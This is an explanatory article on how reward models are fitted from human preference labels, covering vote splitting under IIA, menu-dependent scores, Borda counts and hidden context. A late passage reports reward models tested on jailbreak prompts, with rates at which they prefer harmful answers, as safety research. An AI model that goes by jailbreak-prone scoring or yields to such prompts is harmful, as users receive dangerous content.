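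Family membership may be a proxy for how similar the answers look. In the 2025 votes, decisiveness rises by a factor of 1.12 for each standard deviation of similarity in wording, and the family labels add almost no information once the statistical model includes this similarity. In a set of votes from 2024, similarity in formatting predicts decisiveness better than similarity in wording does, and the family labels still add information. In both sets, similarity in meaning predicts decisiveness less well than surface similarity does.

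### The case for less decisive votes

Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proposes the limited-attention model, which predicts less decisive votes between options that are hard to tell apart. According to Bakshi and colleagues, Xing also finds that Arena votes violate the rule of one score per model. The two accounts differ on the direction in which votes depart from that rule, and votes between related models support Bakshi and colleagues' account.

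Both could still be right about different evaluators. An Arena visitor who can't see a difference between two answers can call a tie, and the main analysis then discards her vote. A paid evaluator who has to pick one would guess, and such guesses would pull the result back towards an even split. The direction of the failure would then depend on how carefully evaluators read and whether the form lets them call a tie.

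### From models to single responses

Arena gives a model one score across all prompts, whereas a reward model scores each response given its prompt. Bakshi and colleagues say their evidence therefore doesn't show that reward models are wrong in the same way. The difference matters because averaging over prompts can break the product rule even if the rule holds for each prompt.

Suppose half the prompts ask for code and half for poems. The new version of a model scores 2 on code and −1 on poems, the old version scores 1 and −2, and an unrelated rival scores 0 on both. The new version is one point ahead of the old one on every prompt, so it wins 73% of the votes between them. Averaged over prompts, the new version beats the rival 57.5% of the time and the old version beats the rival 42.5% of the time. From these rates, the product rule predicts that the new version beats the old one only 65%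 of the time. Votes between the two versions therefore look unusually decisive, even though a reward model that takes the prompt into account would predict all three win rates correctly.

To test this explanation, Bakshi and colleagues scored each model separately on each of 20 topics. The multipliers didn't shrink, and in the 2025 votes they rose to 1.46, 1.20 and 1.24. But each topic contains many prompts, and Arena collects only one judgment per prompt, so these votes can't show what happens when the prompt stays fixed.

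Testing for this dependence requires several judgments on the same prompt. Stiennon and colleagues released such data in 2020, when trained labellers compared summaries of Reddit posts. In some pairs, both summaries were sampled from the same policy, which is the case that matters most for reward models. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 177,467 of the comparisons in this dataset, covering 21,462 posts. They allowed each summary its own quality and estimated a multiplier of 1.17 for same-policy pairs (95% interval 1.08 to 1.24).

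This resembles the Arena effect, but it doesn't hold up well when Bakshi and colleagues fit the training and validation data separately. The multipliers were then 1.02 and 1.08, and both intervals included 1. Among pairs of model-written summaries, votes were less decisive when the summaries were more similar in meaning. The labellers also reported less confidence about same-policy pairs than the estimated gap in quality would predict. Both patterns fit Xing's account better than the near-copy argument. Bakshi and colleagues call the test inconclusive, and it doesn't settle whether two samples from one policy break the product rule.

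They also looked at MultiPref, which compares answers from every pair of its six models about 500 times and so avoids the Arena's uneven sampling. The multiplier for models of different sizes is 1.47, but the interval is wide (0.83 to 2.37) because MultiPref has just one pair of models that differ only in size.

### Language-model judges and a third response

A direct test of IIA has to change the menu of answers, which Bakshi and colleagues did with language models as judges. Eight inexpensive models answered 200 Arena prompts, and four other models picked the best answer from menus of two or three, making 138,400 judgments in all. One menu contained answers from a model, its sibling and an unrelated outsider. The comparison menu replaced the sibling's answer with one from another unrelated model of about the same strength. Under IIA, the odds of the judge picking the outsider over the first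 model should be the same on both menus. If the sibling, as a near-copy, takes votes mainly from the first model, those odds should be higher when the sibling is present.

They were higher by 0.10 in log-odds (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16), or about 10% in odds. That is about a seventh of the shift in Debreu's example, where the odds double (0.69 in log-odds). Matching the replacement's strength to the sibling's was important because otherwise a judge that sometimes picks a position on the list regardless of what is there could produce a shift through that habit alone.

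These odds pool choices over prompts, so they share the weakness of the code and poems example. When Bakshi and colleagues compared choices within single prompts, the average shift fell to 0.03, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.09. Two judges, GPT-4.1 nano and DeepSeek V3.2, still showed shifts of 0.12. The other two showed small shifts in the opposite direction that could be chance. Versions of one model also tended to win and lose on the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.09 for unrelated models. Some of the pooled effect therefore probably comes from differences between prompts.

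The judges' choices also test whether decisive votes in pairs predict split votes in larger menus. In the classical model that groups similar options, one number controls both. Bakshi and colleagues estimated this number from the judges' two-answer choices and used it to predict their three-answer choices. For three of the four judges, the prediction was worse than one that assumed no grouping. A developer who finds unusually decisive votes between near-copies therefore can't infer how evaluators would choose among three answers.

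Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, ran a simpler test on UltraFeedback, a public dataset with several responses to each prompt. Two Llama 3 models judged responses A and B alongside a third response, either C or D. Changing the third response reversed the ranking of A and B in 7.1% to 17.0% of cases. The larger model reversed its ranking less often, and both models did so more often when the third response came before A and B than when it came after them.

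These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often the judges would reverse on an unchanged menu, which Tripathi and colleagues don't report. A judge that prefers A with 90% probability on every menu satisfies IIA, yet two independent judgments would disagree 18% of the time. The higher rate when the third response comes first might mean that the judges read A and B in light of it, or that they are less consistent about responses further down the list.

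In the main experiment of the same work, Tripathi and colleagues compared judging two responses together with scoring each one alone. The judges first picked a winner from each pair. A model then rewrote the loser in a more assertive, wordier or more flattering style without changing its facts. The rewritten response won about 35% of the new comparisons. When the judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the rewrite changed which response they preferred in only about 9% of cases.

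A side-by-side comparison may draw attention to tone because tone is what differs between the responses. The rating scale probably explains some of the gap too, since a change of tone has fewer chances to reverse a ranking when two responses often get the same score. When responses were of equal quality, the judges gave them identical scores about 85% of the time or more, but called a tie in at most 7.3% of direct comparisons.

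Bansal, Dang and Grover had already found in *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) that ratings and rankings can imply different preferences. According to Tripathi and colleagues, this was true of both people and language models. Hsee's music dictionaries illustrate how it can happen. But a person who rates one response 5 and a similar one 6 may be using the scale loosely, so a disagreement between her ratings and her ranking doesn't prove that seeing the responses together changed her preference.

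Some language models violate IIA much more strongly when the options are described by numbers. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between two investment portfolios with stated returns and risks, then added a third that was clearly worse than both. Their IIA index is 1 if the third portfolio doesn't change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other, and 0.5 if those odds change threefold. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.920, Gemma 4 31B averaged 0.122, and five of the twelve models averaged below 0.5.

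The order of preference changed much less than its strength. A ranking could stay the same despite such changes, but the gaps between a reward model's scores would differ from menu to menu. The models most likely to pick an option for its position also tended to have the largest violations, so part of the effect may come from how they process lists. The experiment doesn't test the attraction effect, because the index ignores direction and the third portfolio was worse than both of the others.

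These results matter directly to developers who train on labels from language models, but they are weak evidence about people. A language-model judge doesn't get tired, skim the last paragraph or remember the previous set of responses, and its position bias may be quite different from a person's.

### People and larger menus

The PRISM dataset has human judgments on larger menus. In the opening turn of each conversation, a participant wrote a prompt, saw up to four short answers on one screen and rated each from 1 to 100. The answers came from models drawn at random from a pool of 21, so it was random which menus contained near-copies. Bakshi and colleagues analysed 7,990 of these turns and treated the top-rated answer as the participant's choice.

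Ratings for two versions of one model on the same screen had a correlation of 0.50, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, which again fits correlated noise. The effect on choices was less clear. When one version was joined by the other as an option, the log-odds of choosing a model outside the pair over the first version rose by 0.17, but the interval ran from −0.06 to 0.39. The clearest shift was for Claude 2.0 and Claude 2.1, at 0.40 (0.08 to 0.69). There was no detectable shift for different sizes of a model or for models from the same lab.

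PRISM has only two version pairs, and one of them supplies most of the evidence. Its participants also wrote their own prompts, so the analysis compares different answers to different questions. A controlled experiment would fix one prompt and two responses, show each evaluator a randomly assigned third response, and check whether the third response changes the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. None of these studies did that with people, and none varied what evaluators had read earlier while keeping the current set of responses the same.

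If three responses are about equally popular, such an experiment would need about 200 independent labels per menu to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as a doubling of the odds at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a shift of 0.10, the size that Bakshi and colleagues found among language-model judges, would take about 9,400 labels per menu. Collecting that many for every prompt would be far too expensive, so researchers would have to pool prompts and show each prompt equally often with each third response.

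### How steady are the labels?

The experiment would also have to show some evaluators the same menu twice, since people can change their answers even when the menu stays the same. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared two answers to a query from their own ChatGPT history, only one of which drew on personal memories. Ten participants returned three days later and judged some of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

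Ten people are too few to give a precise rate, but 68% agreement is what we would expect if each person picked her favourite 80% of the time. If a study with people found that 30% of choices reversed after the menu changed, that figure alone would not be evidence of menu dependence.

Luce's rule concerns probabilities, so it is compatible with random changes of mind, but careless answers can look like menu dependence. Suppose an evaluator answers at random 10% of the time, the rate Christiano and colleagues assumed, and otherwise prefers A to B nine times in ten. When she sees only those two, her odds of choosing A over B are 6.1 to 1. If C is added and is as popular as A and B combined, her considered choices still favour A over B by nine to one, but random answers make up a larger share of the times she picks A or B, so the odds fall to 5.6 to 1. Bakshi and colleagues allowed for such lapses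 when they modelled their language-model judges, and estimated rates from zero to 7%.

Conversely, menu dependence can be mistaken for noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM for pairs of near-identical answers to near-identical prompts that the same person had rated. In 20% of the 683 pairs they found, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases with identical text and attributed 57% to the participant having no real preference.

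That may be the right explanation for a greeting. But PRISM participants rated opening answers alongside others, and those others can differ even when the prompt and the answer are the same. A plain "Hi there" might get a higher rating next to two garbled replies than next to two charming ones. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare repeated ratings of an answer when the alternatives stay the same with repeated ratings when they change.

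Inconsistent ratings can also bias the average. In PluriHarms, the second dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, people rated how harmful various prompts were. On pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person rated one wording of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor 100 and another wording 0. People with above-median inconsistency rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

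Collecting more labels from the same mix of people wouldn't remove that difference. Part of it could be a ceiling effect, though, because if someone rates almost everything near 100, her repeated ratings can't differ much. The ratings are also of prompts, so they show how unstable a judgment can be but not how evaluators choose between responses.

Asking evaluators what influenced their choices is unlikely to reveal this dependence. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 online participants choose between pairs of AI responses and explain each choice on the next page. On four trials per person, that page showed the response they had rejected and told them they had selected it. Participants failed to detect the swap in 91% of these 200 trials. One participant chose a response explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the swapped-in response for a factual claim that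 the chosen one didn't contain.

Psychologists call this choice blindness. The participants couldn't look back at the pair, and some may have skimmed both texts. Wu made the swap after each choice, so the experiment doesn't show that the original choice was arbitrary or that a different set of responses would have changed it. But someone who can sincerely defend a response she rejected can't be relied on to say whether a third response affected her choice.

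## What goes wrong when evaluators choose from more than two responses?

An evaluator has to read the prompt before judging any response to it, so each judgment costs less if she sees more responses at once. For this reason, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI experiment, asked evaluators to pick the best of four continuations of a text. They fitted the reward model by minimising, for each choice,

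−log( e^(r(x, chosen)) / Σ e^(r(x, y)) ),

where the sum runs over every response on the menu. With two responses, this is the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model. With more than two, it is the loss for Luce's rule, so it assumes IIA.

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) shows that this small extension can make a reward model give a higher score to the response that most people like less. The paper begins with a version of Debreu's example in which the messages "dog", "cat" and "feline" are guesses at someone's favourite pet. "Feline" corresponds to the second recording of the symphony.

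Developers use Luce's rule to infer scores from choices, the reverse of its use in Debreu's example. Suppose half the people choose "dog" from the menu of three and the rest split evenly between "cat" and "feline". The fitted score for "dog" is then ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the score for "cat", even though as many people prefer cats as dogs.

### How a majority loses

The same error can reverse a ranking. Xu and colleagues imagine a population in which 60% of people like one kind of message and 40% like another. Each person always chooses the kind they like and picks at random among messages of that kind. If a menu has two messages of the majority's kind and one of the minority's, the majority splits its votes, so its messages get shares of 0.3 each and the minority's message gets 0.4. In the scores that reproduce these shares, the minority's kind leads by ln(4/3), or 0.29. If the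 menu has one message of each kind, the shares are 0.6 and 0.4, and the majority's kind leads by ln(3/2), or 0.41.

Everyone in this population chooses carefully and consistently, and collecting more labels from the same menu would only make the wrong answer more precise. The error doesn't show up in the loss either, because the fitted scores reproduce all three shares exactly.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, proposes that adding a near-copy of one response should barely change a reward model's scores for unrelated responses. The fit above fails this test. The survey also notes that a language model's responses to a prompt often cluster around a few meanings and styles, so near-copies should be common on menus sampled from one model.

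### The failure condition

When developers sample menus from the starting model, the mix of responses varies from one menu to the next. Let ζ be the probability that the starting model produces the majority's kind, K the number of responses on each menu, and p the share of people in the majority. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the fitted score favours the minority's kind if p < F(ζ), where

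F(ζ) = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K).

F is the average share of responses that are the majority's kind on menus containing both kinds, the only menus that can affect the score gap. If the two kinds had equal scores, Luce's rule would make every response on a menu equally likely to win, so the majority's kind would get a share F of the choices. If its actual share, p, is less than F, the fit has to give the majority's kind a lower score than the other kind.

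Suppose the starting model produces the majority's kind 80% of the time. For menus of three, F = (0.8 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512 − 0.008) = 0.288 / 0.48 = 0.60. A 60% majority is exactly at this threshold, so the two kinds get equal scores. For menus of four, F = 0.3904 / 0.5888, or about 0.66. A 60% majority is below this threshold, so the minority's kind scores about 0.30 higher.

| Starting model's share of the majority's kind | Threshold, menus of 2 | Menus of 3 | Menus of 4 | Menus of 9 |
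|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 50% | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| 90% | 50% | 63% | 71% | 84% |

With menus of two, the threshold is always 50%, so a majority in this population can't lose. Pairs can produce reversals only when preferences are more complicated than these. With larger menus, the problem gets worse if the starting model already favours the majority's kind of response, because more responses of that kind appear on each menu and split the majority's votes. If the starting model mostly produces the minority's kind, the minority's votes split instead, and the fit exaggerates the majority's lead.

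A second round of training can therefore undo the progress of the first. Suppose evaluators choose from menus of three, 60% of them prefer one kind of response, and the starting model produces each kind half the time. The first reward model correctly favours the majority's kind. If training raises that kind's share to 90% and the developer samples new menus from the improved policy, the threshold rises to 63%, so a reward model fitted to the new labels alone would favour the minority's kind. In their work on summaries, Ziegler and colleagues sampled new menus from the current policy during training, but they also kept the earlier labels.

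### What happens to the policy

Xu and colleagues prove that under the same condition, the probability that the trained policy produces the majority's preferred kind of response goes to zero as the amount of data grows. DPO also fails then, because with this loss it produces the same policy as fitting a reward model first. In simulations with the 80% starting model and the 60% majority, both methods learned to produce the majority's kind from menus of two and the minority's kind from larger menus. They also show that methods meant to make a policy mirror the population can fail even when evaluators choose between only two responses.

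The collapse is this complete partly because Xu and colleagues multiply the reward by the number of labels but not the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the penalty hardly matters once the dataset is large. Under the more usual objective, with a fixed β, the gap of 0.30 from menus of four would lower the share of the majority's kind from 80% to 75% if β is 1, and to 17% if β is 0.1. The policy moves in the wrong direction in both cases, but the drop is severe only when β is 0.1.

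The failure also depends on how consistently people pick the kind of response they like. Suppose each person follows Luce's rule but gives a higher value to the kind she likes. If each person picks that kind 80% of the time when she sees one response of each kind, the fitted scores come out equal on the menu with two responses of the majority's kind and one of the minority's. If people pick the kind they like less often than that, the majority's kind gets the higher score. The repeated judgments of ChatGPT answers described earlier are consistent with people picking their favourite about 80% of the time, which is at this boundary, but those comparisons were not between two kinds of response with near-copies of each.

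Some randomness in each person's choices therefore makes a reversal less likely, but it doesn't restore IIA for the population. *Measuring IIA Violations in Similarity Choices with Bayesian Models* (2025) gives an example with two equally large groups that each follow Luce's rule exactly. One group chooses a and b in the ratio 2 to 3 on every menu, and the other in the ratio 9 to 1. The combined shares are 25% for a and 30% for b when the third option is c, but 55% and 20% when it is d. The order changes because c and d attract different groups, and the group that is less attracted to the third option has more influence on the combined shares of a and b.

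### The Oppenheimer experiment

Xu and colleagues also tested the failure on real text, using the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer briefly, while GPT-4 added details such as Oppenheimer's role in the Manhattan Project. They built two training sets of 800 menus each. Menus in the first set had one answer from each model, while those in the second had one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

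GPT-4 also played the annotators. In 30% of cases, the researchers told it to choose as someone who wanted a concise answer, and in the other 70%, as someone who wanted to learn more about the question. It chose an answer from GPT-4 about 70% of the time on both kinds of menu. The researchers then trained a reward model on each set, using PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, as the base, and tested it on 1,000 new pairs.

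The reward model trained on pairs agreed with the simulated annotators on about 70% of the test pairs and almost always scored the GPT-4 answer higher. The model trained on menus of four agreed on fewer than 50%, worse than guessing, and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answer higher.

This is what vote splitting predicts. Three GPT-4 answers that share 70% of the choices get about 23% each, less than the 30% that goes to the single GPT-3.5 answer. If Luce's rule held, two more GPT-4 answers would have cut the GPT-3.5 answer's share from 30% to 12.5%. (In their own illustration, Xu and colleagues start from a 40% share and write that IIA would raise it to two-thirds. It would actually lower it to two-elevenths. The slip doesn't affect the experiment.)

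The experiment shows that the error also occurs in a neural network that reads text, but the test was narrow. It used one prompt, one small reward model and no human annotators, and it did not train a policy. GPT-4 wrote three-quarters of the answers on each menu of four, so the reward model should favour GPT-3.5 only if GPT-4 gets fewer than 75% of the choices. GPT-4 got 70%, which is close to that threshold. If it had got 80%, the larger menus should have given the right ranking.

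The instructions to the simulated annotators probably made the votes split unusually cleanly, because each annotator wanted one kind of answer and had little reason to prefer one answer of that kind over another. Bakshi and colleagues' language-model judges had no such instructions, and adding a sibling model's answer shifted their odds by only about a seventh as much as complete splitting would. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a pre-registered test of Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option. Every added option changed the odds between the correct option and a rival by more than run-to-run noise, but similar options only partly substituted for each other. When votes split less, the kind of answer that most annotators prefer loses less often.

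Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with human annotators or a range of prompts. The closest later work is a simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), where adding a third option to synthetic preferences made RLHF reverse its choice between the first two.

### Splitting the menu into pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest that developers could convert a judgment on more than two responses into several pairwise labels, but they don't test this. Whether it works depends on what the evaluator was asked to give.

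In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, labelers ranked all the responses they saw for each prompt, between four and nine of them. OpenAI trained the reward model on every pair in the ranking, which gives six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. In the example menu, the 60% majority ranks both of its preferred responses above the minority's, and the minority ranks its own first. Each of the majority's responses therefore beats the minority's by 60 to 40, as it would if evaluators had seen only those two.

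Now suppose the evaluator only picks a favourite, and the developer records it as beating each of the others. Call the majority's two responses A and B and the minority's C. Among 100 evaluators, 30 pick A, 30 pick B and 40 pick C. The developer then records 30 wins for A over C and 40 for C over A. The 30 people who picked B also prefer A to C, but the developer doesn't record that. With randomly sampled menus, this method fails under the same condition as before, p < F(ζ), since a win for either kind counts once for each rejected response of the other kind.

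A developer can also fit rankings without splitting them into pairs. The Plackett-Luce model extends Luce's rule to rankings by applying it to the first choice, then to the second choice from the remaining responses, and so on. Lambert reports that the developers of the Starling chatbots used a loss based on this model. The table compares the four methods on the example menu.

| What evaluators provide | How the developer fits it | Predicted chance that the majority's kind wins a pair (true value 60%) |
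|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | Every pair | 60% |
| Full ranking | Plackett-Luce model | 67% |
| One choice | Luce's rule on the whole menu | 43% |
| One choice | Chosen against each rejected response | 43% |

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) proves that both ways of fitting rankings recover the right scores if the Plackett-Luce model is true. With enough data, fitting the whole ranking is also more efficient. But this advantage depends on IIA, and in the two-type population the Plackett-Luce fit is less reliable. It exaggerates the majority's lead on the worked menu. On a menu with one response of the majority's kind and four of the minority's, it scores the minority's kind slightly higher, while the pairs from the same rankings still favour the majority's kind 60 to 40.

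Converting rankings into pairs fixes vote splitting, but each evaluator's preferences can still depend on the menu. If a decoy makes an evaluator prefer B to A, she ranks B above A, and the resulting pair records the same preference. Ranking is also more work than picking a favourite, and an evaluator may order the responses she likes least with little care. *Principled Reinforcement Learning* cites advice to compare no more than seven options, which is fewer than the largest InstructGPT menus.

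### Which labels are exposed

The labels most at risk come from evaluators who see several responses and choose one. Product interfaces collect many choices like this. *Human Preference Score* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) used 25,205 choices from a Discord channel where people typed a prompt, received several images (four in 94% of cases) and sent one back to the bot for refinement. These choices were used to train a scoring model to rate the chosen image above the others. If three of the four images are similar portraits and the fourth is a landscape, people who want a portrait may split their votes among the three.

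Xu and colleagues point to tools that suggest replies to a customer-service agent, who sends one of them or writes her own. If the tool suggests three apologies and one refund, agents who want to apologise divide their choices among the three apologies. Training the tool on these choices could make it suggest refunds more often, even if most agents would rather apologise.

Several recent versions of DPO also use the Plackett-Luce model to compare one preferred response with many rejected ones, including *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) and *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions. *Mult-DPO* (2026) extends the approach to recommender systems, with several preferred items as well as several rejected ones. Whether these methods are at risk of vote splitting depends on the data as well as the loss. If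 a developer creates the rejected responses by adding errors to a good one, everyone should prefer the good one, so votes shouldn't split. The risk arises when the label records a choice among responses and different people would have chosen different ones.

Labels that are vulnerable to vote splitting can still train a useful model. Human evaluators preferred Ziegler and colleagues' policy for descriptive writing to the untuned model 86% of the time, although its labels were choices from menus of four. If evaluators largely agree on what counts as vivid description, there are no opposing groups whose votes could split unevenly. The evaluators in that project were also far from decisive. Even the researchers agreed with one another on only about 60% of menus in the sentiment and summary tasks.

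Testing a reward model on more menus of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because a model that has learned the effects of vote splitting may predict those choices well. The developer has to test it on pairs of responses, as Xu and colleagues did.

Choices from larger menus also provide information that choices between pairs don't. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that choices from menus of three can reveal which options people's tastes group together, provided the fitted model allows correlated noise. In the pet example, every pair splits 50 to 50 whether or not "cat" and "feline" mean the same thing. On the menu of three, shares of 25% each for "cat" and "feline" and 50% for the other option show that the two words mean the same thing, while three equal shares would suggest three separate tastes.

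## Why can the fitted score depend on which responses were sampled?

Suppose a prompt asks for a birthday message to a colleague. Response A is a joke, B is warm and well written, and C is warm but clumsy. Half the evaluators rank them A, B, C. Another 40% dislike the joke and rank them B, C, A. The remaining 10% find C more sincere than B, and they split evenly between A, C, B and C, A, B. Each evaluator sees two responses at a time and always picks the one she ranks higher. A then beats B 60% of the time and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time.

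The labels break the product rule, even though each person is consistent and no choice depends on which other responses are available. From the results for A against B and B against C, the rule predicts that A should beat C 93% of the time. Because no scores fit all three results, training finds the closest fit, which depends on how often each response appears in the data. When A and B are equally common, the reward model scores A above B if C makes up a tenth of the samples, but B above A if C makes up half.

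### A score is an average over opponents

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why. Let q(z) be the probability of drawing response z to show to evaluators, and suppose the developer has unlimited labels. A small increase in the score of y improves the fit if y wins more often than the model predicts, and worsens it if y wins less often. At the best fit, the two rates must therefore be equal for every response in the data:

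Σ q(z) · P(y chosen over z) = Σ q(z) · σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left side is y's average win rate against responses drawn from the data, counting a comparison of y with itself as half a win. The right side is the average win rate that the scores predict, and it rises with r(y). So a response with a higher average win rate always gets a higher score. Munos and colleagues describe the score as an implicit comparison between a response and the distribution the model was trained on.

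This gives the point at which A and B change places. If C's share of the samples is c, then A and B each have a share of (1 − c)/2. When A and B have equal scores, the right side is the same for both, so their average win rates must be equal too. Those rates are

A: 0.5(1 − c)/2 + 0.6(1 − c)/2 + 0.55c = 0.55

B: 0.4(1 − c)/2 + 0.5(1 − c)/2 + 0.9c = 0.45 + 0.45c.

They are equal when c = 2/9, or about 22%. Below that share A gets the higher score, and above it B does.

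| C's share of samples | A's average win rate | B's average win rate | Fitted chance that A beats B (true value 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 49.5% | 56% |
| 22% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| 33% | 55% | 60% | 45% |
| 50% | 55% | 67.5% | 36% |
| 80% | 55% | 81% | 21% |

Adding copies of C raises B's fitted score relative to A's, because B nearly always beats C, while A beats it only narrowly. The clumsy message C acts like a decoy for the polished message B, except that it changes the fitted scores without changing any evaluator's choices.

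The effect on a policy can be large. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the penalty constant β is 0.1, the reward model from the first row would make A nearly ten times as common as B, while the reward model from the 50% row would make B almost 300 times as common as A.

### When the dependence disappears

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites proofs that, if the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, the true scores satisfy the condition above for any sampling distribution and the usual fit recovers them. The data must still link all the responses, either by including every pair or through a chain of comparisons, because the fit could give any score to a response that evaluators never compared with the others.

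Munos and colleagues prove the converse. If the best-fitting scores get even one pair wrong, some other sampling distribution over the same responses leads to different scores. Their proof makes one response in the misjudged pair more common. In the birthday example with equal shares, the fit gives A a 45% chance against B, and the true figure is 60%. Now let B make up two-thirds of the samples and the other two a sixth each. A's true average win rate becomes 57.5%, while the old scores predict about 50%, so they are no longer the best fit. (The theorem says that the gap between the two misjudged responses changes. The proof shows only that some gap does.)

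Having too few labels is a different problem. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which evaluators like two responses equally, but most of the comparisons involve only one of them. The reward model may score the common response accurately but misjudge the rare one. If the Bradley-Terry model is true, more labels on the rare response will fix that. In the birthday example, however, more labels drawn in the same proportions only make the fitted scores vary less around the same values.

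*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, suggests treating the Bradley-Terry model as a local approximation that holds for the sampled responses. A reward model may therefore judge the starting model's usual responses fairly well but do poorly once training has changed which responses the model usually gives.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

A response's average win rate against the alternatives is its Borda count, a measure from voting theory. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that ordinary preference learning ranks responses by this count if developers sample pairs uniformly, have unlimited labels and allow each response any score. The condition from Munos and colleagues extends the result to uneven sampling, with each alternative weighted by how often it appears.

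Siththaranjan and colleagues studied hidden context, meaning facts that affect a label but are not recorded with it. These include the evaluator's identity, the criterion she applied, her mood at the time, and any information she has that the reward model is not given. They proved that fitting a reward model to the labels averages over these hidden facts for each pair of responses, then ranks the responses by their average win rate.

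The reward model can rank a majority's favourite second. In one example, 60% of people value response A at 10 and the rest value it at 0. 90% value B at 3 and the rest value it at 1, while everyone values C at 2. So 60% of people prefer A to either alternative, and 90% prefer B to C. A also has a higher average value than B, at 6 against 2.8. But when the three are sampled equally, A's Borda count is 0.57 and B's is 0.60, so the reward model ranks B first. If A and B are equally common, A ranks first only when C makes up less than a quarter of the samples.

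Evaluators can also benefit from answering strategically under this rule. Suppose the 60% who like A falsely report that they prefer C to B. B then beats C only 30% of the time, B's Borda count falls to 0.40, and A comes first. Social choice theorists have long known about this weakness of the Borda count. To exploit it, an evaluator would need some idea of the other candidates and evaluators. Such exploitation is probably rare in paid labelling but easier for an organised group of users.

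Pairwise labels are not enough, in general, to determine which response has the higher average value. If half of a population would gain 3 from switching from A to B and the other half would lose 1, the vote splits evenly, even though B is better on average. The vote also splits evenly if the first half would gain 1 and the second half would lose 3, but then A is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. A chatbot trained on their labels would leave out this information, which matters a great deal to a minority of users.

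If hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution for every response, the fitted scores still rank responses by average value, under mild conditions on the noise. In the joke and grant examples, the noise doesn't have the same distribution for every response, because people disagree about the jokes and grants much more than about the alternatives.

### Scores with a spread

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each response a distribution over possible scores. A joke that people either love or hate should get widely spread scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each response, and predicts that response a beats response b with probability Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)). Another assigns probabilities to ten evenly spaced scores.

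They tested this on a public dataset in which some labels mark the more helpful response and others mark the less harmful one. The reward models were fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B. They tested each model on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and counted how often it scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
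|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, average score | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious score | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten values, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten values, cautious score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the 1st percentile of a response's distribution, so it penalises responses on which the two criteria disagree. Compared with the ordinary model trained on both kinds of label, it cut the jailbreak rate by about half in the ten-value version but only by about a fifth in the mean-and-variance version. Each version was about two points less accurate than the ordinary model. The spread could also help detect when labels mixed the two criteria. In the mean-and-variance version, differences between responses'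 average scores accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness labels and 77% on the harmlessness labels, but only 53% on the combined set.

The experiment made the criterion harder to infer than it was in the original dataset. There, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human evaluators, it agreed with them 63% of the time. Prompts can reveal much of the information a dataset omits, which makes the failure less severe.

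A spread doesn't fully solve the fitting problem either. The mean-and-variance version can't match all three win rates in the birthday example, although the version with separate values can, by making the joke's score either very high or very low. Both versions also treat the scores of two responses as independent, so they predict a nearly even split between two copies of a divisive joke, even if one copy has an obvious mistake and everyone prefers the other.

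### Scores that contradict everyone

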